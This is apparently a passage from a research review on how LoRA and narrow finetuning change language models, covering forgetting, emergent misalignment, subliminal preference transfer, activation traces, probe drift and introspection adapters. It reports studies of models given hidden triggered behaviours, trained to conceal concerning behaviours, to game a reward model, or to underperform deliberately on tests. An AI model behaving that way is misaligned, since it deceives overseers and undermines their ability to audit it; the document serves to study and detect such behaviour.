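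LoRA forgot less than full finetuning in most of the experiments, even when both did equally well on the new task. But in RoBERTa, a small language model, LoRA with high learning rates produced many intruders and more forgetting than full finetuning did. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost earlier tasks faster than full finetuning, and the lowest ranks lost them fastest. Low rank therefore doesn't guarantee that training affects only the new task. Loss on pretraining text doesn't measure whether the model's choices changed, but training that makes a model worse at predicting unrelated text could plausibly also change unrelated decisions.

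### Insecure code at eighteen ranks

Cundy suspected that low rank might make such side effects worse. An adapter with too few directions to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code may produce such code most easily by strengthening a malicious persona the model already has. A very small adapter would do little to learn the skill or strengthen the persona, and a very large one could learn the narrow skill as full finetuning would. If this hypothesis is right, emergent misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks.

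Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times at each rank. As the rank rose, loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily, while average misalignment rose, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but misalignment was so rare in this model that a few answers could shift the peak.

Other features of the experiment could also have affected the shape of the curve. Adapters that learned the task better answered ordinary questions with code snippets more often. The judge tended to rate these answers as incoherent, which excluded them from the count, and this alone could make misalignment appear to fall at high ranks. Above rank 192, Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision to fit them in memory. Memory limits also kept him from running full finetuning, the most important comparison for the hypothesis.

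Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, and Cundy acknowledges that it shouldn't have if the limit on rank were the only cause. The full finetuning of GPT-4o on incorrect advice also produced broad misalignment without any limit on rank, so low rank isn't necessary for the effect, though it may strengthen it.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning shows more clearly how rank affects a trait, because the trait is unrelated to the content of the training data. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then use the rest to finetune a student that starts as a copy of the same model. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

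Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at many ranks, using 10,000 number sequences. Before training, 9.5% of the model's answers mentioned a cat. The rate was 10.7% after training at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.2% at rank 256. Results for other animals followed a similar inverted U, with the peak at a different rank. Full finetuning didn't transfer the preference at all.

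The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. With the prompt used in training, which introduces the model as Qwen, the rank-8 student mentioned cats in 39.0% of its answers. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 2.6%. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and lost most of it by switching the adapter on everywhere except that word. At ranks below 64, the adapter's largest singular direction alone reproduced most of the effect. What the student learned therefore seems closer to a strong association with its own name than to a preference it would express in any context.

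However, Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, they found no inverted U. With about 25,800 sequences, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. The rank-one student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully finetuned student. Nief and colleagues probably got weak results at the lowest ranks because their learning rate was too low for those ranks.

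Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which each student expressed the trait most strongly, excluding rates that made the students incoherent. Their figures therefore show how strong the effect can get, not how strong it would be in ordinary use.

Other constraints can have the same effect as low rank. At rank 256, students trained on 10,000 sequences barely acquired the preference, but penalizing large adapter weights made it about as strong as in a rank-8 student, or stronger. More training data also strengthened the preference, provided the examples were new rather than repeated. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these conditions push training towards simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to account for the teacher's numbers than thousands of small adjustments to digits.

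In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), rank mattered much less. Students based on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, trained on 100,000 number sequences. The average log-probability of answers that showed the trait rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and by 3.42 at rank 256, and it rose for all 12 students at each rank. The larger dataset may explain why high ranks did well here, though the model and the measure also differed.

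These results are almost the opposite of what we would expect if low rank restricted LoRA to style. A single direction is enough to change a stated preference, and the tightest constraint gave the strongest change. A limit on rank seems more likely to hurt when a task requires many separate rules, such as the insurance procedure's 55 steps, than when it requires one broad shift.

### Learning a new moderation rule

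Companies often want a model to apply their own rules instead of the ones it learned in training. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested whether LoRA helps a model do this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct whether to remove or allow medical claims and possible hate speech, first without stating a policy. Then they introduced a more permissive or more restrictive rule. They looked only at cases where the model's original decision went against the rule's general direction, which for a restrictive rule meant all the posts the model had allowed. Override success is the share of these decisions that changed.

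They compared a system prompt that stated the rule with rank-16 adapters trained on examples labelled according to it.

| Model and subject | New rule | Prompt only | LoRA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama, hate speech | Permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama, hate speech | Restrictive | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Llama, medical | Permissive | 69.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama, medical | Restrictive | 10.2% | 45.2% |
| Mistral, hate speech | Permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% |
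| Mistral, hate speech | Restrictive | 58.1% | 11.6% |
| Mistral, medical | Permissive | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral, medical | Restrictive | 67.4% | 49.5% |

LoRA did worse than the prompt in six of the eight conditions. In three of those six (both permissive medical ones and Mistral's restrictive medical one), the researchers ran out of suitable data and trained on only about 500 examples instead of 1,500. For the permissive medical rule, most of those examples were labelled "remove", which would push a model away from the new rule.

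Among the conditions with enough data, the steepest falls were for the restrictive hate speech rule. Barreto and colleagues treat them as a sign that finetuning can increase a model's resistance to a new policy, but the way the training data was labelled may explain them instead. The dataset sorts posts into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Under the restrictive rule, the label was "remove" for the first two classes and "allow" for the third. Most of the posts that Llama had originally allowed were in the third class. The finetuned model was therefore trained to keep allowing them, but the measure counted it as a failure when it did.

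We can calculate how much this matters from the percentages reported for each class. Of Llama's 127 test cases for this rule, 99 were in the third class, so a model that followed its training labels perfectly would have scored only 28 out of 127, or 22.0%. The LoRA model scored 21.3% and agreed with the labels in 116 cases, compared with 86 for the prompted model. A Mistral model that followed its labels perfectly would have scored about 16%.

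At least for Llama, the adapter learned the rule in its training examples quite well. That rule was milder than the one in the prompt, which told the model to remove anything that could be considered offensive, and to remove "when in doubt". The study can't show whether a higher rank would have helped in the other conditions, because it used only one rank and didn't compare LoRA with full finetuning. It also adapted only the attention matrices, the setup that did worst in Thinking Machines' experiments.

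## What probes and before-and-after comparisons can show

In the moderation study, Llama's adapter seemed to resist a new rule mainly because of the scoring method. Comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning can reveal changes that such scores miss, but it can also mislead. Activations may change a lot just because all the training examples were about one subject, and a probe may stop working even though the model still represents the information.

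### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow finetuning is training on examples that all concern one subject or task, as in most of the experiments so far. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for its effects on text that had nothing to do with the training data. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations in the middle layer:

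δ_j = mean(h_finetuned,j − h_original,j)

This average pointed clearly to the training subject. It would have carried little information if finetuning on investment advice, for example, changed only how a model handled questions about investments. The researchers translated each difference into words with Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records which token the model produces next. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the training data. For a Qwen model finetuned on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

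Steering with the differences gave similar results. When the researchers added the difference vector to the finance model's activations and asked it for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks. The steered answers generally resembled the finetuning data in format and content.

The study covered 33 finetuned models, built on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice. Another six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

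Minder and colleagues measured how informative the differences were by giving them to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been finetuned for. Other agents could only chat with the original and finetuned models. A grader scored each agent's description of the finetuning from 1 to 5. Roughly, a score of 2 meant the agent had found the general subject, and 4 or more meant it had found specific details.

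| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent recognised the love of cats without sending any prompts. The chat-only agents did well mainly on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly show what they have learned.

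### A marker of the subject or a new policy

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by representing baking all the time, even before the text has mentioned it. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's. If δ̂ is δ scaled to length one, the new activation is

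h' = h_finetuned + (δ̂·(h_original − h_finetuned))δ̂

They replaced the trace's direction in three small models with implanted false claims. All three became worse at predicting their finetuning documents, so the trace had helped with those. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the trace was overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse at this, but replacing other directions had a similar effect on it.

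Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced it substantially, and with 40,000 web texts no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the mixing weakened the implanted beliefs only moderately. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text reduced the trace to the baseline, but belief in the false claims also fell markedly.

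These results count against treating a large internal change as evidence that a model decides differently. The change may only mark the subject of the training data, and Minder and colleagues measured its effect on text prediction, not on choices. The results also don't support the view that finetuning changes only style, because the traces carried content as well as format. In two of the three models, much of the implanted belief remained after the trace had faded, so a faint trace doesn't mean that finetuning changed little.

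A constant difference can also change a model's disposition, as in the risk-seeking adapter that Wang and colleagues replaced with a single vector. To find out whether a particular difference does this, researchers need to remove it and check whether the model's choices change.

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give three reasons for caution about such experiments. Training on one subject doesn't directly constrain how the model behaves on other subjects, so odd behaviour can appear there. It can also make the subject unusually prominent in the model's activations. Finally, they suspect that what the model learns is more fragile than after conventional training and generalises less well to related tasks. One commenter on the article, who had worked on models that hide a skill behind a password, reported a toy experiment in which the hiding was more fragile after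 finetuning than after training from scratch.

Minder and colleagues found that broad finetuning, such as the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, leaves little or no detectable trace. Findings about narrowly finetuned models may therefore not apply to a developer's main post-training. They are more likely to apply to adapters that customers train for a single purpose. Cloud and Slocum point out that companies such as OpenAI let customers train and deploy narrowly finetuned models.

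### Why an old probe can fail

If a probe for risky options worked on the original model but fails after finetuning, the model may have lost the information or may now represent it along a different direction. The model may also represent risk as before while the texts have changed, for example if the probe was trained on courteous answers and is now tested on blunt ones.

A layer with only two activation numbers, x and y, can show the difference. In this example, the original model places risky options at (1, 0) and safe options at (−1, 0). The probe classifies an option as risky if x is above zero, so it is always right. The table shows four ways its accuracy could fall to chance on a test set that is half risky and half safe.

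| What changed | Risky options | Safe options | Old probe | Refitted probe | Old probe in the original model, same texts |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Information lost | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Direction turned by 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Finetuning added (3, 0) everywhere | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Texts changed, model did not | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 100% | 50% |

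When a probe trained on the original model fails on the finetuned model, a new probe can be trained on the finetuned model's activations. If that probe also fails, the information is gone, or at least a linear probe can no longer read it. If the old probe also fails when the original model processes the same texts, the texts caused the failure.

Turning the direction by 90° and adding a constant have the same effect on accuracy, but they change the old probe's scores differently. After the turn, every option has the same x, so the scores can't distinguish risky options from safe ones. After a constant is added, every risky option still scores higher than every safe one, and moving the threshold from 0 to 3 restores the probe's accuracy. The traces that narrow finetuning leaves on all text could easily add such a constant, so researchers should check how a probe ranks the options as well as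 its accuracy.

A probe that still works after finetuning doesn't prove that the representation stayed where it was, because in practice the change is often partial. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the example, the probe is right 97.7% of the time before finetuning. If finetuning turns the direction by 60°, the old probe picks up only half of the separation but is still right 84.1% of the time. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise reports that, in reasoning models trained on another model's outputs, probes for harmful requests fitted on the base model often still worked although the direction had moved.

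*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes both drift in how a model represents information and real loss of that information. When training continued, the accuracy of probes that had matched the model fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. Rotating the activations back recovered about half of the accuracy lost to drift, and full recovery needed a more general linear correction, of rank 16 to 64. But when training pushed activations to resemble a reconstruction of themselves, freshly trained probes became less accurate too, so the information itself had been lost.

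Probes can fail even more badly when the inputs change. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained probes on one visual style in an image model and tested them on another. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was −58.8, mainly because the activations had a different scale in each style. After the researchers rescaled the probes' outputs, R² was 0.164 in one direction and 0.313 in the other, so the probes had carried over some information.

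Two precautions make such tests more reliable. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checked that its truth probes worked on new data from the model they were trained on before applying them unchanged to finetuned models. Without this check, a probe that never generalised could look like one that finetuning had broken. To look for rules that finetuning had suppressed, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fitted a probe after every layer and reported the best result, so it wouldn't miss information that had survived at only one layer.

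Drift and loss can occur together in real models. Laubrock found that old probes lost much of their accuracy at the last position of the prompt after post-training, though they still worked partially in most cases. Refitted probes could also recover the information there, but in four of the six model families they did worse than before on at least one set of texts. A refitted probe may also respond to something other than what its labels suggest, as the adversarial truth probes for implanted claims showed.

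### Describing a weight change in words

Researchers must interpret the numbers that probes and activation differences produce. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead trained models to describe their own finetuning, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 rank-one adapters, each making a model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only if the user's message began with the right code. They then trained one more adapter, of rank 16, on 4,660 of these models to make each model name its hidden topic when asked what it had been trained on.

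On the 100 models left out of training, a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76. Asking the finetuned models without the extra adapter gave 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38. The method also worked on higher-rank adapters and, less consistently, on fully finetuned models. It still scored above 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

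A second adapter learned to summarise the news event described in a model's finetuning stories, and scored 4.22. But each adapter did poorly on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news events and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as asking the models directly.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic. For each of five base models, it failed on all 100 test models. This matters because a policy includes when a model does something as well as what it does. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can find its hidden topic by partly activating the behaviour, but would have to work backwards through whatever detects the code to find the code itself. If so, these descriptions are a kind of behavioural evidence and don't show that the model can inspect its weights.

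Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to much more varied behaviour. Working with Anthropic, they finetuned hundreds of models in eight categories. Some models learned habits close to style, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, and others learned policies, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They trained a single adapter to make these models describe what they had learned, then trained it further to produce accurate reports rather than inaccurate ones.

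The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours and extra training not to admit it. An investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model. With the adapter, its guesses included the right behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the model's internals.

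The adapter was less successful with more complex models. One had learned 52 habits that all served a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the reward model used in training (a model that grades answers). The adapter revealed 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim. In nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher, it often revealed that the model had learned not to refuse. As with the trigger codes, though, the reports never included the condition for the behaviour, which here was the cipher.

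False reports are another serious limitation. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an introspection adapter to the original model, many of the habits it reported came from the adapter's own training set. They also applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, and 33.0% of the answers claimed such behavior. The rate was 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't do this. Suppose one model in ten underperforms deliberately, so the odds are 1 to 9. A single such claim multiplies the odds by 33.0/15.8, or about 2.1, raising the probability only from 10% to 19%.

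Even a rank-one introspection adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the finetuned models already represent what they have learned in an accessible form, and the adapter only helps them express it. This fits the view that light training changes how a model uses information it already has. But it doesn't show whether the original finetuning changed only the model's style or also how it decides, because a model could describe either kind of change equally well.

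### A test with three finetuned models

A better test would vary style and policy separately. Researchers could train three adapters of the same rank on the same prompts about gambles. Suppose the original model is courteous and cautious, and its choices fit the formula from the coin toss example, which values x euros at x^ρ, with ρ = 0.5.

- The blunt control learns to answer in one blunt line, but its training examples keep the original model's choices.
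- The blunt risk-taker learns the same blunt style, with choices that follow ρ = 1.
- The courteous risk-taker learns the choices that follow ρ = 1, in the original model's courteous style.

Mixing ordinary text into all three training sets would reduce the traces of the subject. Any remaining trace should be similar in all three models, so it would largely cancel out when researchers compared the models with each other rather than with the original.

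The test should use gambles on which the two policies disagree. Given a sure 80 euros or a coin toss for 200 euros or nothing, a model with ρ = 1 prefers the toss (100 against 80), and a model with ρ = 0.5 prefers the sure sum (8.9 against 7.1). If the toss pays 500 euros, both prefer the toss, so the choice doesn't distinguish them. Some questions should not involve money, such as a choice between a slow, reliable train and a fast one that is often cancelled. As before, researchers would score the log-odds of the option letters, with the options in both orders.

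The risk-takers might choose the toss because they overestimate the chance of winning. With ρ = 0.5, a model that put this chance at 70% would value the toss at 9.9 and prefer it to the sure sum. To check, researchers could fit a new probe in each model for how likely an event is, using statements about other subjects such as the weather, and then apply it to the gambles. A probe fitted on the gambles themselves could hide the error by learning to convert the model's 70% into the correct 50%.

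Activation patching would show where the difference between the models arises. Researchers would give the same gamble to the blunt risk-taker and the blunt control, then copy activations from the risk-taker into the control. They would copy activations at the tokens that describe the gamble in one run, and at the later tokens that ask for a choice in another.

| View | Choices in new situations | Refitted probe for the chance of winning | Patching the blunt risk-taker into the blunt control |
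|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning selects a style | Both risk-takers choose like the control | 50% in all three models | Neither swap changes choices in new situations |
| Finetuning changes beliefs | Both risk-takers take more risks | Above 50% in both risk-takers | Copying the description is enough to make the control take more risks |
| Knowledge stays and its use changes | Both risk-takers take more risks | 50% in all three models | Copying the description does little, and copying the later positions makes the control take more risks |

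The predictions for style assume a strict version of the view that finetuning changes only style. Someone who holds a looser version, in which finetuning can also select a policy the model already had, would expect the results in the last row. So would someone who thinks finetuning changes general dispositions but not beliefs about the world. The experiment can distinguish a changed belief from a changed use of the same belief, but "disposition" and "use of knowledge" may be two names for the same result.

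Patching will probably have a partial effect, so it helps to express the effect as a share of the difference between the two models. Suppose the control's log-odds for a toss are −2 and the risk-taker's are 0.4. If copying the description raises the control to −1.8, it transfers 0.2 of the 2.4 difference, or 8%. If copying the later positions raises it to 0.2, that transfers 92%, and the result favours a change in how the model uses the description. The layer also matters, because Laubrock's swaps gave a clear separation from layer 14 onward but a less clear one in lower layers. Model stitching could then help locate the responsible weights.

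Comparing the courteous risk-taker with the blunt one tests whether the policy is independent of the style. If the same activation difference separates both risk-takers from the control, and copying it changes choices but not tone in either style, the difference represents the policy rather than the style. The two risk-takers could also make the same choices for different reasons. If the blunt one became cautious again whenever a prompt asked for a courteous reply, it would have learned to take risks only as part of being blunt.
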